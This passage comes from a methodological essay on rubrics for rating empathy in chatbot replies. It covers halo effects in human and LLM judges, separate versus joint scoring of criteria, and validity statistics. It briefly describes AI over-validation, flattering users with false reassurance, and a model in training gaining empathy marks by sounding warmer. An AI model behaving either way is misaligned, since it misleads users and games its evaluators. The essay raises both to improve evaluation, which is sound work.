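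Every point on the scale also needs an anchor, which is a good reason to have few points. In reply to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack, EPITOME gives "I understand how you feel" as an example of a weak interpretation and "This must be terrifying" as an example of a strong one. Comparative anchors, such as "more perceptive than most replies", work badly because the rater may not know what most replies are like. When Chen, Swartz and colleagues revised their instructions for an LLM judge, simplifying the definitions reduced noise more than elaborating them did, and requiring the judge to cite specific cues made its scores more consistent.

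The evidence on how many points a rating scale should have is mixed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and LLM judges agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement rose by about 20 percentage points when yes-or-no grading replaced a three-level scale. But it measured agreement with macro F1, and random guessing among equally common options scores about .50 with two options and .33 with three, so most of the gain could come from the higher score for guessing.

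Some criteria don't apply to some messages. If the woman asks only for the care home's visiting hours, a reply that gives them without sympathy hasn't failed. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) assesses the patient's message first, to decide whether it calls for an emotional reaction or an interpretation at all. Raters can do the same by marking a criterion "not applicable" before they read the reply, so that they don't use the mark to excuse a poor reply. Those cases should stay out of the average, because counting them as 0 would reward models for expressing sympathy when the message doesn't call for it.

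Finally, raters should be able to tell from the criterion when less of a behavior is better. The lowest score is best on three parts of Lend an Ear: unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing emotions. The later study subtracts these scores from the other three to get a total, so a reply that does none of the six and a reply that does all six fully both total 0. Keeping the two groups separate avoids this. Other qualities are good only up to a point. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, a co-author of both studies, describes over-validation, in which a model treats feelings as facts or avoids a hard truth by telling someone they did everything right. Such a reply gets full marks on a scale where 5 means "validates very much".

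### A rubric for the reading glasses

The draft below applies these steps to the woman's message, with three dimensions scored from 0 to 2. It measures what the reply says to her, not how she feels afterwards.

| | Understanding | Concern | Invitation to say more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names no feeling, or any feeling the message gives no grounds for | Expresses no care for her | Doesn't invite her to continue |
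| 1 | Names a supported feeling but not what lies behind it | Uses only a stock phrase, such as "Sorry to hear that" | Asks a closed or general question, such as "Do you want to talk?" |
| 2 | Names a supported feeling and ties it to something she wrote | Expresses care in words beyond a stock phrase, even if it misreads her | Asks an open question about something she wrote |
| Near miss, scored 0 | "I understand how you feel" | "Guilt is common among relatives" | "Is there a friend you could call?" |
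| Not applicable | She asks only for a fact | She asks only for a fact | She wants to stop, or needs urgent help |
| When to stop | Extra guesses can only lower the mark | Repeating the sympathy adds nothing | One good question is enough |

The accurate reply says that she feels guilty because she promised him this wouldn't happen, so it gets 2 for understanding. Its other sentence, about guilt being common, might comfort some people, but the rubric counts it as information, so the reply gets 0 for concern. It also gets 0 for invitation because it contains no questions.

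The warm reply gets 2 for concern because it expresses sympathy, says she deserves a rest and tells her "I'm really glad you wrote." It gets 0 for understanding because nothing in her message suggests relief. It also gets 0 for invitation because the quoted line is welcoming but doesn't ask her to go on.

| Reply | Understanding | Concern | Invitation to say more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
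| Warm | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A short reply can do all three things: "You'd promised him, and it sounds as though the guilt came back when you found his glasses. I'm so sorry, this is a hard night. What went through your mind when you saw them?" This reply would score 2 on each. The rubric still needs the separate condition that fails any reply that exploits her.

The anchor for concern includes the words "even if it misreads her" so that the score doesn't depend on whether the model understands her. The drawback is that a model can score 2 for concern with kind words that miss the point.

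Raters will probably find invitation the easiest dimension to agree on and understanding the hardest. Invitation scores are also the most likely to vary separately from the others. Chen, Swartz and colleagues found that in LLM ratings of about 120,000 turns by therapists, exploring formed its own component, while interpretation, emotional reaction and reflection grouped together. The evaluator should add some replies that ask good questions and some that ask bad ones, because raters who give every reply 0 for invitation agree perfectly without showing that they can tell replies apart.

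### Checking the criteria before anyone relies on them

One way to check the criteria without rating any replies is to give them to experts in random order, without their headings, and ask how well each criterion matches each objective. If the experts match "expresses care for her" to understanding as strongly as to concern, the definitions need revising. Experts who want to be agreeable may say that everything matches, so the evaluator also includes plausible criteria that belong to none of the objectives.

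*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) automates this method, which comes from educational testing, for rubrics that score AI agents' work. A language model played five experts, each of whom rated every criterion against every objective from 0 to 3. The researchers added some criteria that belonged, along with criteria from a neighbouring field, general statements about quality and obviously irrelevant criteria. If a rubric is sound, its own criteria should score clearly above the ones that don't belong. For the empathy rubric, criteria that don't belong might be "explains how care homes support new residents", "is clearly written" and "cites a reliable source".

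Simulated experts are convenient, but they may share a language model's blind spots, so human experts should do the matching at least once. Averaging the match scores can also reward rubrics that break the rule of one idea per criterion. When Aich and colleagues deliberately merged pairs of criteria, the rubrics scored higher for relevance, because a merged criterion touches more objectives. The model they asked to find faults directly also did poorly, recognising only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

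Another way to test descriptions is to have people match responses to them. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), raters chose which of four plain-language descriptions best fit each response, without seeing the technical labels. They chose the intended description for 96% of the responses in one category but only 73% in another, where the response offered comfort instead of what the person needed. The description of that second category is the one that needs rewriting.

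Even good agreement between raters may come from sharing the dimensions' names. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three LLM judges score two models' answers to 100 writing tasks. When each judge wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at about .24 on average. When the researchers gave the judges five shared names (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but let each write its own criteria, the correlation rose to about .62. Song and colleagues attribute 62% of agreement to shared structure, apparently because the increase is 62% of the higher correlation. Sharing the full criteria as well made little difference, raising the correlation for one model's answers from .54 to .61 and lowering it for the other's from .70 to .65.

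Song and colleagues go too far in calling the agreement an illusion. Judges who invent different dimensions are rating different things, so we should expect them to agree less, and nobody collected human ratings to show which scores were better. The tasks also had nothing to do with empathy. But the result means that agreement between judges can't show that they are using the criteria, because a judge that sees the heading "Concern" may rate whatever it associates with the word.

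An evaluator can easily test this by having the judges score the same replies twice, first with only the three names and then with the full criteria under neutral headings such as A, B and C. If the two sets of scores are nearly the same, the anchors have had little effect. The warm reply is a good test case because a judge going by the name alone may well give it credit for understanding.

Rewriting the criteria that LLM judges dispute can increase agreement between the judges without increasing their agreement with human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the criteria on which five LLM judges disagreed most, then tested the new versions on summaries, medical conversations and ordinary dialogue. On the summaries, agreement between judges rose by .069 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria had almost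 no effect, so choosing the disputed ones helped. But the judges came no closer to the human experts. On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement improved according to the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. An evaluator who revises a rubric should therefore set aside some human ratings and check each new version against them.

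## How one impression spreads across separate scores

Even when the criteria are clear, one impression can affect several scores. A rater who has just given the warm reply a 2 for concern still has to score its understanding, and the reply's kind tone may influence that score too. Psychologists have studied this problem, called the halo effect, in people for more than a century. The evidence on LLM judges is newer and harder to interpret because studies of the effect have measured different things.

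### Halo in human raters

The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term "halo" in 1920, after reviewing ratings from a 1915 study of men's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) quotes his observation that the ratings were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated". The evenness was as suspicious as the strength, because some pairs of traits should correlate more strongly than others. Intelligence, for example, probably matters more to technical skill than to reliability. A single influence on all the ratings is a simple explanation for such even correlations. Thorndike concluded that raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling influenced how they rated each quality.

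Kim, in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, sets out three explanations that researchers have proposed since. Under any of them, the warm reply could get a mark for understanding that it doesn't deserve. A rater may like the reply as a whole and mark everything up, especially if the overall score comes first on the form. Or the reply's warmth, which is easy to see, may influence the mark for understanding, which is harder to judge. Or the rater may be unable to tell the two criteria apart, perhaps because the descriptions are unclear. Kim traces this last explanation partly to a 1981 review by William Cooper. Better anchors should help a rater who confuses the criteria, but they won't do much for one who scores the reply higher because they like its tone.

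Cooper defined halo as "putatively inflated correlations". The inflation is putative because nobody knows what the correlations would have been without halo. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt made this a central objection in 1993, arguing that real overlap between dimensions also produces high correlations, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that halo is present.

It isn't clear that halo makes ratings less accurate. An earlier meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer, which Kim describes, found only a weak relation between halo and accuracy. One reason is that accuracy depends on what the ratings are for. If the aim is to rank people on overall performance, ratings that all reflect a general impression can make the ranking more reliable. Halo might therefore do little harm when a developer is choosing the most empathetic of five models, but it could do a lot when the developer is deciding whether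 to work on a model's understanding or its manner, because it shrinks the differences between the sub-scores.

### Rubrics that cause halo

Sometimes separate scores move together because of the rating form rather than the rater. Humphry and Heldsinger investigated what looked like a strong halo effect in a statewide test of narrative writing in Western Australia. They argue that much of it came from the layout of the rubric, a grid in which every criterion had the same number of levels. Most rubrics are grids because they are easy to write and mark. But no theory of learning predicts that children pass through the same number of stages in organising a text as in choosing its subject matter.

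If a criterion has more levels than raters can distinguish, they may fall back on an overall judgement or repeat the number they gave in the row above. If it has too few, they can't record differences they see. The descriptions in a grid can also overlap. In the Australian rubric, a story reached level 2 for form by having a beginning and a complication, and level 2 for organisation by having "two or more connected ideas", which a story with a beginning and a complication almost always has. A careful rater would give 2 for both, and an analyst would mistake this for a halo effect. Training raters can't fix this overlap. Humphry and Heldsinger propose giving each criterion its own levels, and say that restructuring their rubric in this way substantially reduced the problem.

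The draft rubric for the reading-glasses message is also a grid, with three levels for each of its three dimensions. Its levels don't overlap in the same way, because a 2 for concern is compatible with any score for understanding. But nobody has shown that three levels is right for every dimension. If raters in a pilot can't consistently tell a stock phrase from more personal sympathy, concern should have two levels. Understanding might need four. The evaluator can rescale the scores afterwards, so there is little reason to give every dimension the same number of levels.

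The order of the criteria may also affect halo. Kim had 11 newly trained raters score 30 essays by learners of English on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They saw the criteria in the standard order, in reverse and in random order. Halo in the group was about equally strong with the standard and reversed orders, and weaker with the random one. This suggests that keeping the same criterion first matters more than which criterion it is. Eye-tracking research that Kim cites found that raters looked longest at the leftmost criterion on the form, so a fixed order may make one quality stand out in every essay.

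Eleven raters is a small group, and the usual group-level signs of halo in this kind of analysis are indirect. They show whether the criteria come out about equally difficult, which could also happen without halo because of the essays themselves. But randomising the order takes almost no effort, so the evidence doesn't need to be strong to justify it.

### Three studies of LLM judges

Feuer and colleagues reported correlations above .93 between criteria as different as safety and style. The four judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which newer models have long since replaced. The correlations are rank correlations averaged over the judges, but Feuer and colleagues don't state whether they calculated them from individual answers or from the average scores of whole models. The result would mean something different in each case.

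Suppose that 30% of the variation in each criterion comes from how capable a model is in general, and that the other 70% is unrelated from one criterion to the next. Across individual answers, two criteria would then correlate at .30. If the evaluator first averages each model's scores over the benchmark's 500 queries, the unrelated part almost disappears:

*r* = .30 / (.30 + .70/500) = .995

The models that Feuer and colleagues compared in this analysis ranged from a tiny 2022 model to GPT-4, so they certainly differed in general ability. A correlation of .93 between model averages would therefore be unremarkable, although the same correlation between individual answers would be strong evidence that the judges hardly distinguish the criteria.

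Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five criterion scores predicted each judge's overall verdict. The criteria explained at most 13% of the variation in individual verdicts for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode, and 74% for GPT-4o-mini. But once the benchmark's usual procedure had turned GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into a ranking of models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the ranking hides how loosely the judges follow the rubric, which seems right. The DeepSeek result is also hard to explain as a simple halo effect, because a single impression behind all the scores and the verdict would have made the verdict easy to predict.

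The instructions probably also added some overlap. They told the judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and they included following any style instructions under correctness. A judge that followed the prompt exactly would therefore have given related scores.

Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters*, from August 2026, used a statistic meant to remove real overlap. Twelve judges from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies, three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's general quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the part of the score that the model doesn't predict. If a judge's residuals for two competencies are high on the same essays, something besides general quality is raising both.

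Residual halo, Sunkavalli's term for the average correlation between a judge's residuals, ranged from .15 for two Claude Sonnet models to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The ordinary correlations in the same ratings ranged from .48 to .79. The .93 from Feuer and colleagues would therefore not be comparable with the .15 here, even if both studies had used the same essays and judges.

Whether .15 to .49 is a lot depends on how people do. In the planned comparison, the judges averaged .26 and trained human raters about .15. But the people had rated different essays, in English, on a different rubric. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits, and analysed everyone together:

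| | Judges, median and range | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | .19 (.07 to .36) | .36 and .47 |
| Second set of essays | .37 (.27 to .58) | .53 and .59 |

The direction reversed, and no judge in either set showed more residual halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. This doesn't show that LLM judges have less halo than people, because the human ratings gave values of only .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the judges. The human values were probably higher with the judges included because the 11 judges outweigh the two people in the model's estimate of each essay's quality. Someone who likes an essay more than the judges do will then have high residuals on every trait, which looks like halo but may be a reasonable difference of opinion. Sunkavalli also decided on this check after seeing the first result, and treats the question as open. There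 is no credible evidence that these judges show either more or less halo than trained people.

In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of Feuer and colleagues' result. Humans and an LLM judge rated AI tutors' feedback on computer science assignments along 16 dimensions, such as specificity, motivational tone and factual errors. Several dimensions correlated positively in the human ratings, but most pairs had correlations near zero in the LLM judge's ratings. Qian and colleagues attribute the human pattern to a halo effect and see the judge's more mechanical separation as an advantage.

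Their data also fit less flattering explanations. Human raters scored 200 pieces of feedback, and the judge scored 2,000 others from a partly different set of tutors. Three people split most of the 200, so a generous rater could have raised every dimension at once on their share, much as the simulated patients could have in Hong Kong. The judge was GPT-4.1, fine-tuned by the researchers on 100 of the human-rated examples.

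The judge's scores also had little room to vary, because it gave most tutors nearly full marks for content. The best tutor averaged 99.4 out of 100 over six dimensions, each scored from 0 to 2. Losing one mark lowers the score by 8.3 points, so at most about 7% of that tutor's feedback can have lost any marks. Dimensions on which almost everything gets a 2 can't correlate much, even if one impression influences all of the judge's scores.

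Low correlations between dimensions don't by themselves show that a judge is rating well, because random scores would also be uncorrelated. The trained judge agreed with people on the content dimensions at a kappa of only .32, so some of the apparent independence of its scores may be error.

| What the judges rated | Criteria | Statistic | Correlation between criteria | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
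| Chatbot answers | 5 | Correlation of scores | Above .93 for most pairs | Very unequal models and overlapping instructions raise it |
| Student essays | 5 | Correlation of residuals | .15 to .49 | It depends on which raters share the analysis |
| Tutoring feedback | 16 | Correlation of scores | Near 0 for most pairs | Scores near the maximum lower it |

None of these studies rated a virtue. The closest were motivational tone in the tutoring study and friendly tone, which the chatbot study included under style. So an evaluator can't look up how much halo effect to expect in ratings of understanding and concern, and has to collect ratings that can reveal it.

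### One criterion at a time, or all at once

Each call to an LLM judge starts without any memory of the last one, whereas a human rater can't forget the mark they have just given. An evaluator can therefore score each criterion in a separate call, sending only the conversation, the reply and that criterion, instead of sending the whole rubric and asking for all the scores together.

Sunkavalli tested separate calls on 125 of the Brazilian essays with six of the cheaper judges. The median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. This is the most direct evidence that separate calls reduce halo, but the test was exploratory, and Sunkavalli did not check whether the separate scores were more accurate. Part of the drop could also be noise. If each call has its own random variation, scores from five separate calls will correlate less than five scores from one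 call, even when the judge's underlying assessments are the same. Averaging scores over several runs before calculating the correlations would help rule this out.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examined the same choice with four small open models as judges. The researchers use "rubric interference" to mean a change in the verdict on one criterion caused by the other criteria in the prompt. They compared separate and joint verdicts, reordered the criteria, and added irrelevant ones. Repeating a separate call gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of what they found.

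One of the paper's headline figures is that the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, gave identical verdicts on every criterion in only 36% of medical conversations when it scored the criteria separately and jointly. On single criteria, the separate and joint verdicts agreed 88.7% of the time, so the disagreement is smaller than the 36% suggests. Conversations had up to ten criteria, and if changes were independent, all ten verdicts would match in about 30% of cases (.887¹⁰).

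Another of their tests is closer to a character rubric, with three criteria scored from 1 to 5. Separate and joint scores matched in only 61% to 72% of cases. Longer rubrics made the problem worse. On a set of research questions scored from 0 to 4, the average change in Qwen3-32B's scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

Interference differs from halo because it can also push scores apart. For one answer about business ethics, a judge gave 3 for comprehension and 3 for factuality in separate calls, but 4 and 2 when it scored them together. A judge writing several assessments in a row may introduce contrasts between them, so joint scoring could make dimensions look more distinct than they are.

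Separate scores are not necessarily right either. The researchers compared the judges' separate and joint verdicts on the medical conversations with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1. The separate verdicts were slightly closer to GPT-4.1's for two of the judges, and the joint verdicts were closer for the other two. Seeing related criteria together may sometimes help a judge understand what each is for.

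Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* offers a better test of accuracy, with newer judges and human labels. Three LLM judges gave about 5,000 verdicts on chatbot replies, dialogues, essays and exam answers, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The researchers also repeated some of the whole-rubric calls to see how much the verdicts changed when the call stayed the same.

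| Judge | Cost of separate calls, as a multiple of whole-rubric cost | Verdicts that differed between the methods | Verdicts that differed on a repeat of the whole-rubric call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.82 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.79 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.23 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

More than half of the method's apparent effect was therefore ordinary variation between runs. For all three judges, the rest was too large to be chance, but the two sets of runs were eight days apart and a provider could have updated a model in between.

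Accuracy barely depended on the method. Of 27 comparisons, 16 showed the two methods to be within five percentage points of each other, and seven were inconclusive. Whole-rubric scoring was about six points more accurate in two of the other four, both on essays by language learners, and about five points less accurate in the remaining two.

Agreement with human labels is an awkward test of whether a judge shows halo, because the labels may contain halo too. In one of the benchmarks, correctness labels correlated at .94 with overall helpfulness labels. A judge with the same halo as the human raters would look more accurate than one without it.

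Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The choice of method therefore matters little to anyone who only wants to know which model is best on a criterion, at least when the models differ as much as these did. Feuer and colleagues also take the stable ranking as evidence that scoring everything at once didn't cause the judges' failures. This is less convincing, because if halo adds to every model's score in proportion to its general quality, the ranking will be the same with or without it. To test their explanation, they would have needed to compare the correlations between the criteria under both methods.

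Separate calls stop the judge from basing one score on another, but every call still includes the whole reply. A judge scoring only the warm reply's understanding still reads "Oh, I'm so sorry, what a week you've had", and that line can still raise the score. This may be one reason residual halo in the essay test fell by only half.

Separate calls are still the better default for an evaluation. They remove one possible cause of overlap and make the order of the criteria irrelevant, and the evidence doesn't suggest that they reduce accuracy overall. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many calls, but cost doesn't rise in proportion, because most of it comes from writing an assessment of each criterion, which the judge has to do either way.

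### A plan for collecting the ratings

The plan below covers the draft rubric's three dimensions: understanding, concern and invitation to say more. It needs two sets of replies, because no single set can show both how often the qualities occur together and whether raters can tell them apart.

The evaluator collects an ordinary set of 200 replies from the models under study, each to a different message, to see how the dimensions vary in normal use. At that sample size, a correlation of .50 has a 95% interval of roughly .39 to .60, which is precise enough for most decisions.

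For the other set, the evaluator writes or selects replies so that the dimensions are unrelated. Each dimension can be high or low, which gives eight combinations, and 12 replies for each make 96. The accurate and warm replies about the reading glasses would both belong here. If a judge's scores for understanding and concern still correlate at .50, the correlation must come from the judge, or from replies that don't have the qualities their writers intended. The set can't show how often real replies combine the qualities, for the same reason that Deas and McKeown's balanced training messages couldn't.

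It also prevents the problem in the tutoring study, where nearly everything got full marks. Current models rarely write a reply as cold as the accurate one unless asked, so an ordinary sample may contain almost no low scores for concern.

Every judge should rate every reply, because otherwise differences in strictness alone could make the dimensions correlate. Sunkavalli found that 12 judges' average scores for the same essays varied by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their scores all correlated about equally well with human scores.

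Updates can have the same effect. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and a provider withdrew one judge during the study. The evaluator should collect the ratings within a few days, record the exact version of each judge, and rescore a fixed set of replies if collection resumes later. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes.

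With a fixed budget, it is better to add judges than runs. Sunkavalli separated two kinds of variation in the essay scores: disagreement between judges about particular essays, with a variance of 3,471, and differences between runs of the same judge, with a variance of 1,877. If *j* judges each do *r* runs, the variance of the error in an essay's average score, compared with other essays, is about

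3,471/*j* + 1,877/(*jr*)

Six runs of one judge give 3,784, two runs each of three judges give 1,470, and one run each of six judges gives 891. Three judges with two runs each is a reasonable compromise, because the evaluator needs a second run to tell a judge's real disagreement from its noise. The judges should come from different developers, and none should come from the developer of a model under study, a precaution similar to the one Contreras took.

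The judges' mistakes are related, although the formula assumes they aren't. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, judges from different companies agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded ratings. Taking the median of three LLM judges never reliably beat the best single judge. The researchers also tested Jev, a cheaper kind of judge that returns only probabilities. When Jev was most confident in a wrong answer on those sets, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. If three judges all mistook a caring tone for understanding, their score would therefore be precise and repeatable but still wrong.

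This is why the plan needs human raters, at least for the 96 replies in which the dimensions differ. Like the judges, they should use the same criteria and rate one dimension at a time. Otherwise, a difference between people and judges might only reflect the procedure, as in Sunkavalli's first comparison. Since people remember their earlier marks, it is safest to give each person only one dimension, as many researchers do with the Berlin wisdom criteria. Nine people, three for each dimension, would each rate all 96 replies in a random order.

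The judges should also score the 96 replies with the whole rubric at once, with the criteria in a new random order each time. Comparing these scores with the separate ones shows how much joint scoring changes the results for this rubric and these judges. The evaluator can then decide whether joint scoring, which takes fewer calls, is good enough for later rounds. If the evaluator also wants an overall empathy score, it should come from a separate call so that it and the sub-scores can't influence each other.

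The costs below use the average price per call in Rao and Callison-Burch's study. The lower figure assumes that all three judges are priced like GPT-5.6 Luna, and the higher figure assumes that they are priced like Gemini 3.8 Flash. Long conversations would cost more.

| Ratings | Number | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls: 296 replies, 3 criteria, 3 judges, 2 runs | 5,328 | $2 to $22 |
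| Whole-rubric calls: 96 replies, 3 judges, 2 runs | 576 | $1 to $7 |
| Human ratings: 96 replies, 3 criteria, 3 people for each | 864 | 14 hours, at a minute per rating |

Human time is by far the largest expense, so combining the criteria to save a few dollars makes little sense in an evaluation of this size. An evaluator who has to cut something should reduce the number of ordinary replies the judges rate before reducing the human ratings.

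In training, however, a judge may have to score millions of attempts, with training paused until the scores arrive. At the same prices, a million verdicts would cost about $370 with Luna and $4,100 with Gemini using separate calls, or $200 and $2,300 using whole rubrics. Joint scoring may be worth the risk there, but only after a test on the 96 replies shows that the judge can give the same reply high marks for concern and low marks for understanding. If it can't, the model in training can earn marks for understanding by sounding warmer.

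## Testing whether the dimensions are separate

The evaluator can check whether the ratings of understanding, concern and invitation reflect three distinct qualities or fewer. Each test rules out only some explanations for a high correlation, so it helps to run several on the same ratings. The correlations in the worked example below are invented.

Suppose an LLM judge and a panel of people have both rated the 200 ordinary replies. The judge scored each dimension in a separate call, and different people rated each dimension. The figures in brackets are the judge's reliability across repeat runs and the between-rater reliability of the panel's average score.

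| | Judge: understanding | Judge: concern | Judge: invitation | Panel: understanding | Panel: concern | Panel: invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: understanding | (.90) | | | | | |
| Judge: concern | .82 | (.90) | | | | |
| Judge: invitation | .55 | .50 | (.90) | | | |
| Panel: understanding | .58 | .53 | .35 | (.80) | | |
| Panel: concern | .54 | .55 | .31 | .60 | (.75) | |
| Panel: invitation | .36 | .33 | .75 | .35 | .30 | (.85) |

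### Correcting for noise

Random error in ratings lowers the correlation between them, so two noisy dimensions can look more separate than they are. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Correction raises the judge's correlation between understanding and concern from .82 to .82 / √(.90 × .90) = .91, and the panel's from .60 to .60 / √(.80 × .75) = .77. Invitation remains clearly separate from both, with corrected correlations of .61 and .56 for the judge, and .42 and .38 for the panel.

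Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, define two measures as having discriminant validity if their correlation, after correcting for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. They found that researchers almost always treat this as a yes-or-no question, and they propose four grades instead, based on the upper limit of the correlation's 95% confidence interval. An upper limit below .80 gives no evidence of a problem, .80 to .90 indicates a marginal problem, .90 to 1 a moderate one, and 1 or above a severe one.

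With 200 replies, the interval around the judge's .91 is about .85 to .96, a moderate problem. The interval around the panel's .77 is about .65 to .88, a marginal problem. Both intervals are slightly too narrow because they were calculated as if the reliabilities were known exactly.

The correction assumes that the errors in one score are unrelated to the errors in the other, which is a serious weakness when halo is the suspected cause. If a kind tone raises the judge's marks for both understanding and concern on every run, those errors are related. Because they also repeat, repeat-run reliability counts them as part of the true score. The corrected .91 therefore still contains all of the halo that was in the .82.

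The corrected correlation also depends on which measure of reliability the evaluator uses. If the evaluator used agreement between different judges instead, and that was .75, the corrected correlation would be .82 / .75 = 1.09, but a real correlation can't exceed 1. A result above 1 can come from chance in a small sample or from errors that the two scores share.

### Comparing the judge with the panel

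Rating the dimensions by a second method helps separate the qualities from the way the evaluator measured them. Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements for a table like the one above, which they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Scores for the same dimension from different methods should correlate well. They should correlate better than scores for different dimensions from different methods and, ideally, better than scores for different dimensions from the same method. The dimensions should also show the same pattern of correlations throughout the table.

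| | Understanding | Concern | Invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dimension, judge and panel | .58 | .55 | .75 |
| Highest correlation with another dimension, judge and panel | .54 | .54 | .36 |
| Highest correlation with another dimension, same method | .82 | .82 | .55 |

Invitation easily meets the first three requirements. Understanding and concern meet the first, with reasonable agreement between the judge and the panel, but they pass the second by only .04 and .01 respectively and fail the third. In every case, understanding and concern are closest, and concern and invitation are furthest apart.

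A margin of .04 is too small to rely on with 200 replies, because the 95% interval for the difference between .58 and .54 runs from about −.06 to .14. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take roughly 2,400 replies.

Even good measures can fail these comparisons. In one of the most successful examples Campbell and Fiske give, psychologists rated themselves and were rated by their teammates and assessment staff. The psychologists' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at .48 with their teammates' ratings of their talkativeness. When self and teammate ratings were compared on the same trait, the correlations for these two traits were only .43 and .46.

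The table also gives a rough idea of how much each method adds to the overlap. The judge's two scores correlate at .82, but the judge's score for one dimension and the panel's score for the other correlate at only about .54. The panel's two scores correlate at .60, so its drop to .54 is smaller. Campbell and Fiske treat such drops as a sign of method variance, which is variation due to the way something is measured, and they name halo as the earliest recognised example. Part of the drop comes from disagreement between the judge and the panel, so the drop isn't a direct measure of halo.

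To estimate the overlap in whatever the judge and panel agree on, the evaluator can divide the average correlation between different dimensions across the two methods by the agreement on each dimension:

.535 / √(.58 × .55) = .95

The same calculation gives .54 for understanding and invitation. So the judge and panel respond to something in common when they rate understanding and concern, but it is nearly the same thing for both dimensions.

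A developer usually reads sub-scores by comparing them, for example to see that a model is better at concern than at understanding. The evaluator can test that comparison directly by asking whether the judge and panel agree about the gap between the two scores. If all the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the judge's gap and the panel's gap is

(.58 + .55 − .54 − .53) / √[(2 − 2 × .82)(2 − 2 × .60)] = .11

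With 200 replies, this result is compatible with a true value of zero. The correlation for the gap between understanding and invitation is .57. The judge can therefore help a developer find replies that show understanding without inviting the user to continue, but it is almost no help in finding replies that show understanding without concern.

The judge and the panel are fairly similar methods, since both read the same text and could respond to the same stock phrases. Users' own reports would be a stronger comparison. Campbell and Fiske also point out that the table can only show that a measure differs from the other traits in it, and they suggest including traits that should be unrelated. The evaluator could add a rating of spelling and grammar. If that rating correlated strongly with concern, the likely cause would be a general impression affecting both.

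More elaborate versions fit a statistical model to the whole table. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent paper on extending Campbell and Fiske's framework, says that these versions have been limited because the software often fails to converge on a solution. With three dimensions and two methods, an evaluator can learn most of what matters by reading the table.

### Comparing criteria within and between dimensions

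If each dimension has several criteria, the evaluator can also compare how closely they correlate. Suppose the judge scores three criteria for each dimension. For understanding, they might be naming a supported feeling, connecting it to something the user wrote, and avoiding unsupported guesses. On average, the understanding criteria correlate at .70 with one another, the concern criteria correlate at .64 with one another, and criteria from different dimensions correlate at .56. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, divides the correlation between dimensions by the correlations within them:

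HTMT = .56 / √(.70 × .64) = .84

Researchers commonly take values above .85 as a sign that dimensions aren't distinct, so these two narrowly pass. Feuer and colleagues used the same limit for their LLM judges.

Rönkkö and Cho prove that the ratio is equivalent to the correction for noise, with reliability estimated from the correlations between items. Despite its name, the ratio doesn't use a second method of measurement. In the invented example, if the evaluator adds up the three criteria for each dimension, the totals correlate at .72 and have reliabilities of .875 and .842, and .72 / √(.875 × .842) is again .84. Like the correction for noise, the ratio therefore can't detect halo, because a judge whose general impression influences all six criteria raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

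The HTMT also assumes that every criterion reflects its dimension equally well. In simulations by Rönkkö and Cho where the items differed greatly in quality, the HTMT averaged .88 when the true correlation was .80, which is high enough to fail the usual test. Confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates each item's quality, gave .80. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) modifies the ratio to relax the assumption.

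The .85 limit is also arbitrary. With 200 replies, the interval around .84 is roughly .77 to .91, so another sample could easily fall on the other side of the limit. Researchers also disagree about values in this range. Rönkkö and Cho cite one study that accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct with a corrected correlation of .83, and another that criticised grit and conscientiousness as redundant at .84.

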